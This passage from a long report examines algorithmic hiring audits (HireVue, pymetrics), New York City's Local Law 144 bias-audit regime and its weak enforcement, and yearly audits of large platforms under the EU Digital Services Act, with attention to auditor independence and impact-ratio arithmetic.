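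Kahn was kinder. He thought public relations might have been part of the motive, but he called HireVue a pioneer and noted that the alternative, human judgment, is also arbitrary and biased. That is a reasonable defence of commissioning the audit, but it does little to defend the press release, which could easily have been accurate.

### The cooperative audit of pymetrics

Pymetrics, a start-up founded in 2013, had applicants play twelve short games adapted from psychology experiments. To build a model for an employer, it first had the employer's current staff in the job play the games, and selected the results of 50 to 100 high performers. It trained the model to distinguish these people from a general pool of players, then scored applicants by how closely they resembled the high performers. Before using a model, pymetrics tested it on more than 10,000 earlier players who had reported their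 sex and race. If the model failed the four-fifths rule, pymetrics adjusted it until it passed or dropped it.

The auditors, led by Christo Wilson, had to find out whether pymetrics really did this. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues called the exercise a "cooperative audit", meaning that outsiders examine a willing company and get access that uninvited auditors don't have.

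Pymetrics gave the auditors its source code and eight notebooks, the working files in which its data scientists build models. One notebook was blank and seven came from finished client work, including one that came with all its data. The auditors worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics had set up to keep the code from leaking, and at the end they watched a data scientist build and release a model.

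The audit team first had to decide what passing the four-fifths rule meant for pymetrics's product, because a model's impact ratio depends on what share of applicants the employer advances. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to an employer that uses Pellworth, the invented hiring software. If the top half of all applicants advance, 55% of the men and 45% of the women might pass, a ratio of 0.82. If only the top 30% advance, 34% of the men and 26% of the women might pass, a ratio of 0.76, and the same software would fail the rule. Pymetrics claimed that its models passed at both cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles, and the team required them to pass at both.

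The code did what pymetrics said. It calculated the ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups, and it did not use sex or race to train the models. The auditors then tested whether a dishonest employer could trick the software, for example by supplying data from staff who were all alike, or by having one employee play the games 50 times and passing the results off as those of 50 people. When they fed in corrupted data of this general kind, the software either produced a model that still passed or stopped because it could not find one.

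Pymetrics' staff were a greater risk than its code, because nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the bias test and releasing the model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. Wilson and colleagues thought this gave reasonable protection, since two people would have to collude to release a biased model deliberately.

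The team also looked at missing data. Some players skip games, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players. This could distort the results, because some groups had more gaps than others and groups often played differently. The team tried more accurate ways of filling the gaps in the test data, and the model still passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

The auditors could not settle whether the roughly 10,000 players in the test resembled actual applicants. The players had all come through pymetrics' earlier clients and had volunteered their sex and race. An internal study by pymetrics offered some reassurance about the volunteers. But a model can pass a test on one group of people and fail it on another, and the only sure check is to look at real applicants afterwards. Pymetrics said it did this every year, but the audit did not cover those checks.

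Subject to its stated limits, the team was "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit".

### Who set the questions

The most serious criticism of the pymetrics audit is that the company helped set the standard it was audited against. Northeastern University's contract with pymetrics, agreed in March 2020, defined fairness as meaning that every model ready for use had an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for sex and race, and that pymetrics did not use any model it could not bring up to that level. The auditors turned these conditions into more detailed questions, but they had agreed not to challenge the four-fifths rule, how pymetrics measured it, or the choice of groups.

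They had also agreed not to look at combinations of groups, such as Black women, and this could hide large differences in selection rates. For example, if 100 people from each of four groups applied and an employer selected 50 White men, 50 White women, 50 Black men and 32 Black women, comparing applicants only by race or only by sex would show a gap of 9 percentage points. The gap between Black women and each of the other groups would be 18 points.

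- Men pass at 50% and women at 41%, a ratio of 0.82.
- White applicants pass at 50% and Black applicants at 41%, also 0.82.
- Black women pass at 32%, against 50% for everyone else, a ratio of 0.64.

An employer can pass the four-fifths rule on sex and on race while selecting Black women at less than two-thirds of the rate of any other group. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics had been interested in studying such combinations but worried that it might be sued if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not recognise. That risk was a real constraint on how the company could act on a result, but it gave the auditors little reason not to calculate one.

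Wilson and colleagues defended their independence mainly by keeping their tests secret. By their account, pymetrics knew that they would examine how it built and tested models and that they might use made-up data. But the contract also specified that the team would use such data to test the full extent of the software's ability to remove bias, and it gave a sample of only white men as an example, so pymetrics had a fair idea of what to expect. Most of the notebooks came from work it had already finished, so the warning would have helped only if the company was willing to tamper with them, and the auditors assumed that it was not. Pymetrics itself picked the sample notebooks, five of them at random. In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler argued that auditors generally should not assume good faith.

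The other safeguards concerned money and publication. Pymetrics paid $104,465 in three instalments, as a grant to the university rather than fees to the researchers, and the team received the full amount before handing over its findings. The auditors considered working unpaid but decided that this would exploit the graduate students on the team and set a precedent that only well-funded auditors could follow. Wilson also had to promise not to work for any competitor of pymetrics, which protected the company's secrets but not the audit's independence.

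Pymetrics could read drafts 30 days before publication and remove proprietary information, but it could not edit or block the findings. If the findings were bad, it could use the 30 days to start fixing the problem and have the fixes mentioned in print. Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* provides the contract, work plan, budget and non-compete agreement alongside the final report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. The team removed one section of the report, on how pymetrics trains its models, at the company's request.

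The academic team wrote that report alone. The conference paper on the same audit had eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli. According to a footnote, the company's staff contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not change the audit's methods or results. There is no sign that this is untrue, but it is odd for a company to co-write the paper reporting that it passed, and the conference gave the result an academic standing that a consultant's report would not have had. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, which lists "pymetrics" as a keyword, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) asked the same conference to address conflicts of interest with more than individual funding disclosures.

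### What the two audits could support

Engler preferred the pymetrics audit for its depth and openness. He thought it relevant that academics with other sources of income had done the more thorough audit, while a firm that depended on its fees had done the less thorough one. He suggested that under clear standards the HireVue exercise might count as a case study rather than an audit. He is plainly right about depth, but his explanation is less certain. HireVue says it would have handed over whatever ORCAA asked for, so the difference may have come from ORCAA's method, which starts from the people a system affects. Two cases cannot show whether money, method or the client's attitude mattered most. HireVue also said in its release that it and ORCAA would continue working together on its products. If that was paid work, it gave ORCAA a financial reason to stay on good terms with HireVue, but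 neither the release nor the report mentions a fee for this work or for the audit.

The table sets out how far each audit supports the claims that a customer or job applicant might care about.

| Claim | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests for group differences before releasing a model | Supported by interviews and the company's documents | Supported by source code and attempts to defeat the tests |
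| Models in use select real applicants fairly | Not independently tested | Not tested |
| People with high scores do the job better | Not tested; ORCAA compared scores only with human ratings and psychometric tests | Not tested |
| The company's other products are fair | Outside the scope | Outside the scope |

Hiring software can pass the four-fifths rule without identifying good employees. Given enough applicants, software that picked them at random would tend to pass. Wilson told HR Brew that he had tested only for bias because he was not a cognitive scientist and did not feel qualified to judge whether the games found good employees. HireVue hired a second firm, Landers Workforce Science, to examine validity, and by April 2022 Polli had a validation study under review at a journal.

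Ryan Carrier, the head of ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes rules for AI audits, told HR Brew that neither exercise was an audit. He called each "a consulting gig" because there were no independent standards or certified auditors and the results went back to the company. ForHumanity had launched a course to certify auditors, so he had an interest in taking this view. His description fits the HireVue work fairly well but is too harsh on the Northeastern team, which tested a stated claim against a government rule and published a verdict, although its contract also asked it to suggest improvements.

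The cases also suggest that easy access to an audit report probably does more to prevent audit washing than a contract forbidding misleading quotation, because critics can check the company's claims themselves. HireVue could overstate ORCAA's finding partly because few people would sign the legal agreement required to read the report, and those who did could not share it. Pymetrics had more freedom in some ways, since its contract let it use Northeastern's name in an initial press release. But it could not edit the report, and anyone could compare its statements with the full text. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Polli said the team had audited the company's tests to ensure that they did not produce a disparate impact on race or gender. This is close to the auditors' own summary, but it omits that they had checked only the stage before real applicants arrived.

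### The products since 2021

By April 2022, HireVue had removed the restriction, or at least had put the full report on its website for download. Parker had told Tech Monitor that the company would invite several more external audits during 2021. HireVue's recorded interviews were still in use in May 2024, when a designer applying to the American grocery chain Kroger had to answer five questions on camera, with exactly three minutes for each. He described the experience in The Walrus article *Companies Are Outsourcing Job Interviews to AI. What Could Go Wrong?*.

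Pymetrics became part of Harver, another hiring-software company. In a white paper on Harver's website, pymetrics (2023) promised that it removed bias from every algorithm before real applicants used it and made "frequent checks" afterward. The Northeastern audit supports the first promise for the standard product as of summer 2020 but provides no evidence about the second.

In June 2023 BABL AI examined the games again, for a New York City law that required bias audits. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) states that the fee did not depend on the verdict. BABL AI gave a favourable opinion on bias testing that the company had carried out and presented, whereas the Northeastern team had run its own tests.

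## New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools

BABL AI audited the pymetrics games in 2023 because of New York City's Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. The city council passed it in November 2021, and it took effect on 5 July 2023. It required employers in the city that used certain kinds of hiring software to commission an audit every year and publish the results. Few companies had previously seen a reason to pay for an audit that might embarrass them. The law brought auditors much less work than the city's thousands of employers might suggest. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and by November 2024 had found audits posted by only 31 organisations.

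### What the law requires

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city code excludes tools such as junk-mail filters, calculators and spreadsheets.

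The companies that make the software have no duties under the law, largely because most of them are outside the city and beyond its jurisdiction. If a New York hospital screens applicants with software from the fictional company Pellworth, the hospital has to commission the audit. Pellworth may also buy one to help its sales.

An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024), an auditor isn't independent if it helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or if it has a contractual or financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The fee for the audit doesn't count as such an interest. The law kept the auditee-pays model, in which the employer chooses and pays its auditor. It set up no accreditation for auditors, so anyone without a stake in the tool or the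 companies can offer audits. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that, early on, some client employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent.

The hospital must post a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website, but it can keep the full report private. It must also tell applicants ten days ahead that it will use the tool and explain how to ask for another kind of assessment. It has to grant such a request only if another law, such as disability law, requires it.

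The law (text on intro.nyc) sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts separately, so the theoretical maximum for one tool used all year is about $547,500. One auditor told Groves and her co-authors that it was unclear whether the fine applied to each candidate or to each audit. Rejected applicants can't sue under the law, but they can complain to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it.

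### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to the hospital, and Pellworth's software selects 60 of the men and 45 of the women for interview.

- Men's selection rate: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%
- Women's selection rate: 45 ÷ 200 = 22.5%
- Women's impact ratio: 22.5 ÷ 30 = 0.75

The auditor repeats the calculation for each racial and ethnic group and for each combination of race and sex. Requiring the combinations improved on the 2020 pymetrics audit, in which Northeastern University's team had agreed to leave them out. The law doesn't require tests for age, disability or religion.

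Many tools score every applicant and leave the employer to set the cutoff. The first draft of the rules from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had auditors compare the groups' average scores. The second draft, published in December 2022, replaced the average with the median, the score that half of all applicants exceed (DCWP, 2023). The auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. If 110 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women did so, the rates are 55% and 45%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

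As the pymetrics auditors had recognised, though, the ratio depends on how many applicants advance. If the hospital interviews far fewer than half, the same scores could give very different results:

| Applicants who advance | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half (the city's test) | 110 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.82 |
| Top quarter | 64 of 200 | 36 of 200 | 0.56 |
| Top tenth | 30 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 0.33 |

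If the hospital interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it selects men at three times the rate of women, yet the ratio of 0.82 it publishes is accurate.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues raised this objection in *Local Law 144* (2023), before the law took effect. They imagined two groups whose scores both centre on 50, with one group's scores tightly bunched and the other's widely spread. The groups have equal averages and medians, so both versions of the city's test give a perfect ratio of 1. But an employer that wants only very high scorers will take nearly all of them from the spread-out group.

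They then looked at 77,460 real candidates whom a recruitment company had scored from 0 to 100 with ten models. The company's cut-off was 50. Checking each model for both sex and ethnicity gave 20 comparisons, and in four of them the median test and the company's cut-off disagreed about whether some group fell below 0.8. In three of those four, the median test missed a ratio below 0.8 that the company's cut-off revealed. Three in 20 isn't a high failure rate, but the two tests ought to agree best when the cut-off is in the middle of the scale, as it was here.

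Their remedy was to calculate the ratio at every possible cut-off, then report either the average or the share of cut-offs at which it reaches 0.8. Either figure would show the pattern in the table. But unless the auditor has some idea how many applicants will pass, both figures give as much weight to cut-offs nobody uses as to the real one. When the employer has a fixed cut-off, it would be simpler to calculate the ratio there.

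### No pass mark

Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum impact ratio, so the audit it requires is, strictly speaking, an evaluation. The hospital's 0.75 is below the four-fifths rule's 0.80, but once the hospital has published the figure, it can keep using the software without fixing anything or explaining the gap. The same would be true if the ratio were 0.30.

Publicity was supposed to make applicants avoid employers with bad results, which would make employers want fairer software. But other discrimination laws still apply, and a ratio below 0.80 could draw the attention of a plaintiff's lawyer or the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces them. Neither the city nor the federal government promised to protect employers that published a bad result. The law therefore made the deniability problem worse, because an employer that complied had to post the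 damaging document on its own website.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) suggests that lawyers may have advised some clients to risk the city's fine because a federal case could cost much more. Its example doesn't illustrate this well, because the tutoring company iTutorGroup, the first to settle with the EEOC over a hiring algorithm, paid $365,000 in 2023, less than the city's theoretical maximum fine for a year. But an employer would compare the cost of a lawsuit with the fine it expected to pay, which was close to nothing in the law's first years.

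### The search for posted audits

To test whether an ordinary applicant could find the audits, Wright's team trained 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the team found 18 employers with a posted audit and 13 with a notice to applicants, including 11 that had both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

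The study of 391 employers found 18 audits, but some accounts of the law give the number as 19. That figure comes from an earlier, informal search, in which the researchers found, within a month of the law taking effect, 14 audits posted by employers and five by software vendors. Groves and colleagues also use 19, though in one place they wrongly attribute all of the audits to employers, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) repeats it as the total for the first six months.

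The 5% figure is not a reliable estimate of compliance among all New York employers. The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers had also added employers they already knew had posted audits to the list from which they drew the sample, which probably raised the figure. However, the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants, which could have lowered it.

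The students found the search frustrating. They clicked through an average of 19 pages per search, often without finding an audit, and fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. Employers put the audits in website footers, in FAQs, or among privacy notices and diversity statements. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool. None of the audit reports explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

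Even a perfect search could not have shown how many employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use hiring software, or might use it in a way that the law doesn't cover. It might also be unaware of the law, or be withholding an audit with unfavorable results. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law.

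### How employers' discretion reduced demand

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and the definition gives them a lot of discretion. Under the department's rule, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way.

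Two hospitals that buy the same software from Pellworth may face different requirements. If one gives the score 60% of the weight and the recruiter's opinion 40%, it needs an audit, while a hospital that reverses the weights doesn't. An applicant could get the same score at both but find a published audit for only one, and she cannot check how much weight either hospital actually gave the score. Very few employers will admit to letting software make their decisions, and Groves and colleagues knew of no hiring product that fully replaced human judgment.

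The wording was narrow partly because of lobbying. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the final round of rule-making, including those from 13 civil society organisations, seven software developers and six employment law firms. Campaigners wanted the department to drop the "substantially assist" test because they said employers would use it to exempt themselves. The department kept the test, as industry wanted. Labour unions, whose members the law might have protected, took little part.

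A small follow-up survey shows the effect on demand. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, emailed the employers in Wright's study to ask about their compliance. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and another said it had stopped using AI hiring tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) likewise found employers avoiding the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law.

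An auditor loses business when a client stops using the software, but the city may benefit if the recruiters who take over are fairer. The law doesn't require anyone to measure whether they are. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers consider whether they need the software at all. They would still stop employers from deciding whether the law covers them, by applying it to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result.

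### What auditors told researchers

Groves and colleagues invited 42 people to talk about the new market and interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but didn't think it worked well. One compared it to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others.

The interviewees didn't agree on what an auditor was. Some did the calculations and wrote the report. Others got clients ready for an audit, advised them on fixing problems, or certified that someone else had done the audit properly. Two people who prepared clients refused to call themselves auditors because they thought auditors shouldn't give advice. They also said preparation paid better than the audit, which a client might buy only once a year. Others saw no conflict in selling both, and one said that working closely with clients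 on their data had led to better audits. As two interviewees pointed out, American law has barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit since 2002, but Local Law 144 has no such ban.

Getting data was often the hardest part of an audit. The law required the employer to have the audit done, but the vendor usually held the records and had no duty to hand them over. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process, and two others said that confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers had blocked access. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex and believed that this made bias impossible. One client that had not recorded sex proposed assuming that half its applicants were women, as in the general population. Auditors said that people in the trade still guessed race and sex from names, although the rules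 forbid it.

The rules also let auditors choose which records to use. One auditor said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor added that their own firm would never do this, but readers of a one-page summary cannot tell whether the records were chosen this way.

Auditors also told the researchers that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. This evidence is anonymous and comes from people who would profit from a stricter law. Some auditors with published work declined to take part, and the big consulting firms weren't selling these audits at the time. Still, auditors have little to gain from admitting that audit results are easy to rig.

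### What the published audits contained

The 13 different reports that Wright's students found contained 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspected that employers were hiding low ratios. They knew of one employer that had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a much larger collection of 116 audits in 44 reports, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The two findings are less at odds than they appear, because Wright's reports contained about 30 ratios each, so a small number of low ones could be spread over many reports. Still, the larger collection shows that many employers published an unflattering figure. All of the low ratios were for race, alone or combined with sex.

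Missing data makes many of the better results hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't given their race or sex, and in several the auditor had to leave out far more people than it could count. In the hospital example, the software selected 45 of 200 women and 30% of men, a ratio of 0.75. If there were another 40 applicants of unknown sex, all of them women, and the software rejected every one, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 240, or 18.75%, and the ratio would drop to 0.63. If it selected all 40, the rate would be 85 ÷ 240, or 35.4%, and the ratio would rise to 1.18.

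Gerchick and colleagues calculated the same limits for the published audits that reported how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though the researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the figure dropped to 28%, which is still too high for a reader to take the published ratios at face value.

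An employer's audit may use records pooled from many users of the same software, so it might include few or none of that employer's own applicants. If there aren't enough real records, the auditor may use test data, as 16% of the reports did. In at least one case, the scores came from a random-number generator. Such an audit provides no information about the software, which will usually look fair if the auditor generates enough numbers.

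Many audits also failed to follow the rules. The city requires employers to state when they first used the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date in 86% of audits. More than half contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when the auditor divides by the highest rate. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. One auditor gave its clients a "pass" on various standards, sometimes when demographic data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a client.

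### Auditors who sold the audits and criticised the rules

Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20% of the reports in the collection, and BABL AI produced 16%. Holistic AI and BABL AI published papers arguing that the city's required audits were inadequate, as did Eticas, which sold software for complying with the law.

The critique of the median test came from Holistic AI, where Filippi and the other authors worked. The firm later sold audits under the rules it had criticised. One of those audits, for the property company Lendlease, included no impact ratios for race or ethnicity.

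Lam and colleagues, all affiliated with the firm BABL AI, argued that the city's test was too narrow because statistics alone can't show whether a company is managing the risk of bias. They proposed a "criterion audit," in which an independent auditor decides whether a system meets a public list of conditions, each specific enough for a yes-or-no answer. The version for Local Law 144 has 14 main conditions. Eight concern the bias statistics, such as how the company defined a successful outcome and which data it used. Three cover whether someone at the company is responsible for managing the risk of bias and does so, and three cover whether the company has assessed that risk properly.

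The auditor first learns how the system works, then reviews documents the company submits as evidence for each condition. The auditor checks whether the evidence is true, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation, then publishes a report with an overall opinion and a list of the conditions the company met. The system receives a certificate recording whether it passed or failed.

An audit with this wider scope can find problems that a table of ratios would miss. Lam and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that shows recruiters candidates page by page. Recruiters mostly contact the people on the first page, so a ratio based on who scored above the median would not measure the decision that matters. A company that had assessed its risks would know this, and the auditor could then ask for a ratio based on who reached the first page.

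In BABL AI's version, the company runs the bias tests and the auditor checks the work. Lam and colleagues say that auditors who do their own testing may not be independent enough to judge it. This is a fair point, but it also favours the cheaper method, and they concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. A company can deceive its auditor more easily if it supplies the evidence. None of the 14 conditions sets a minimum impact ratio, so a pass mainly means that the company did the required work and published the result, though job applicants are likely to think it means more.

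Eticas sold a program called ITACA_144, a reduced version of its main auditing software, at what it described as a fraction of the cost of a manual audit. Its founder and its lead data scientist wrote about building the program in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025). They complained that the law let companies use data from any place and any period. The mix of people in some published audits made them doubt that the applicants were New Yorkers, and they wanted the city to require local data from the previous 12 months.

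They also objected to a rule that lets auditors exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Native Americans and Pacific Islanders nearly always fall below that line in New York, and people of two or more races may too once the auditor splits the data by sex. Eticas wanted to abolish the rule, but ratios for very small groups are unstable. Native Americans are about 0.2% of the city's population, so a typical pool of 1,000 applicants might include two of them, and a single decision would move their selection rate from 0% to 50%. Pooling several years of data for small groups would probably help them more than abolishing the rule, though it conflicts with Eticas's own 12-month limit.

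Auditors depend on the data that clients give them, so Galdon Clavell and González Sendino proposed that the regulator pick a small share of audited systems at random and run them again in full, with the developer and the auditor present. This would cost far less than checking every audit, and a client that had doctored its data would risk being caught. The city's current rules require much less. An auditor can do the calculation from a spreadsheet of past results, without the black-box access to the software that Cen and Alur set as a minimum.

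All three firms sold more thorough services than the city required, so they stood to gain from a stricter law. Their technical points still hold up, because a reader can check most of them with simple arithmetic. The firms were less open about their customers, and Holistic AI didn't name the recruitment company whose models had fallen below 0.8.

### The state's audit of the city

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

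The city department relied mainly on public complaints, so the state's auditors tested the system by calling the city's 311 helpline to report hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had received very few complaints and hadn't tried to find out why.

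The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the required information. The department's staff hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

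The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made. All had therefore made some effort to comply, so the exercise could not reveal employers that had ignored the law altogether. Wright and colleagues had thought that the department had no power to look for such employers, but the Comptroller concluded that it had the power and rarely used it.

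The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The first claim is weak, because most evidence would have had to come through a complaints system that was losing three calls in four. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, closer checks on the audits themselves, and more use of interviews and software demonstrations. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators on its own, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had identified.

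Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting Group, one of the two biggest suppliers of these audits, expected tougher enforcement to follow, as did the law firm DLA Piper. Both firms had services to sell to worried employers. DLA Piper advised employers to have lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, the protection that bnh.ai had advertised.

The New York City Council responded in 2026 by passing Local Law 25, which requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, still cited the Comptroller's findings in an August 2026 briefing on employers' use of AI. The briefing also covered changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, which require employers to give notice when they use AI and forbid them to use it in a discriminatory way. New York's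 Local Law 144 requires employers only to test their tools, publish the results and notify applicants, so using a biased tool does not in itself break that law.

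## Yearly audits of large platforms under Europe's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay an outside auditor every year to judge whether they have complied with the Act. It applies this rule to services that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population. New York's law, by contrast, makes employers publish figures and leaves readers to decide whether they are good enough. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the companies directly and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover or accept binding promises to change instead, as Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026).

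*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) connects the audits to years of calls for someone to verify the data that platforms publish about themselves. The audits also created a market with very rich clients, and established accounting firms took most of it.

### From risk assessment to published report

Each year a platform starts by assessing its own "systemic risks". Under Article 34 of the Act, these include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children, whether the cause is the platform's design, its algorithms or how people use it. Article 35 requires the platform to take reasonable measures against the risks it finds.

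Each company writes its own risk assessment, so it can frame a risk to suit itself. In its assessment for 2026, X accepted that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it mostly discussed images made elsewhere (Scott and Jahangir, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). At the time, the Commission was investigating X over such images made by X's chatbot, Grok.

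The platform next hires an auditor and must give it access to data and premises. The audit covers much more than the risk assessment. In the first round, auditors worked through 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Many are mundane, such as publishing the platform's terms in every official EU language and telling anyone who reports a post what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision.

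Auditors can check a duty like that with a controls test or a substantive test. In a controls test, they look at whether the platform has a procedure for sending out its decisions and follows it. In a substantive test, they look at the results, perhaps by drawing 200 reports at random and counting how many people got an answer. Substantive tests give better evidence of what users experienced, but KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that auditors didn't consistently disclose which kind they had used.

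For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", or explains why it can't reach one. It makes recommendations with any opinion other than "positive". The opinions are meant to give "reasonable assurance", a term from financial auditing which means that the auditor has done enough work to be fairly confident, but does not guarantee that nothing is wrong.

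The platform then has a month to adopt a written reply, called an audit implementation report. It can refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons and says what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report within three months, but may remove confidential material from the public version. The Commission can take the results into account, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, but it doesn't have to act on a negative opinion.

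### The rules on independence

Article 37 of the Act keeps the practice of companies paying their own auditors, but limits it. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row. Its fee can't depend on the audit's result.

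*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds detailed rules on how auditors should work. It gives examples of services that create a conflict of interest, including consultancy, training, software and content moderation. For example, a firm that helped TikTok write its risk assessment could not audit that assessment six months later, although a firm that advised TikTok on something unrelated to the Act presumably could.

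The regulation's eighth recital, in its explanatory preamble, ends with a sentence added after the first draft, stating that the conflict-of-interest rules should not exclude firms that have carried out the company's statutory financial audit. Terzis and colleagues call this a clear invitation to the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) and wonder whether PwC or EY would hesitate before publishing a negative report on Meta's or Google's recommendation algorithms.

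The sentence has a practical justification, since nearly every company of this size uses one of the Big Four to audit its accounts, and a ban would have left even fewer firms to choose from. But it also means that a firm can risk losing a far larger contract than the one for the DSA audit, and the ban on contingent fees does not remove that risk.

Other gaps are less obvious. The platform's compliance officer responsible for managing the risks also organises the audit. Auditors may hire subcontractors for technical work, and Terzis and colleagues doubt that the final report would always include a subcontractor's negative findings. The Act also creates no body to license or discipline the auditors, as American law did for financial auditors after Enron collapsed. And the ten-year limit on keeping the same auditor doesn't stop a company from replacing one it dislikes after a single report.

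### Who audited whom

The first 19 platforms and search engines published their audit reports in November and December 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the audits (Albert, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 2025). The table combines auditors named by Albert, by DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) and by Tech Policy Press.

| Auditor, first round | Services include |
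|---|---|
| EY | Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Google Search, Pinterest, Snapchat |
| Deloitte | LinkedIn, Booking.com, Zalando |
| KPMG | TikTok, AliExpress |
| FTI Consulting | X |
| Holistic AI | Wikipedia |

The remaining six services, owned by Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, also used one of the three accounting firms. Many of the auditors already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press. Holistic AI, one of the two biggest suppliers of New York's bias audits, won only one client, the non-profit encyclopedia Wikipedia.

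In 2024, before the first reports came out, Terzis and colleagues described three possible futures for this market. Accounting firms might absorb algorithm auditing into their usual business, start-ups might overtake them, or universities and non-profits might set the standard. The first round closely matched the accounting-firm scenario. In the second round, published in late 2025, only X and AliExpress of the original 19 changed auditors.

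### What the auditors concluded

KPMG compared the two rounds of audits in January 2026. The study includes some of KPMG's own audits and ends with a list of staff for potential clients to contact, but its figures come from public reports.

| | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
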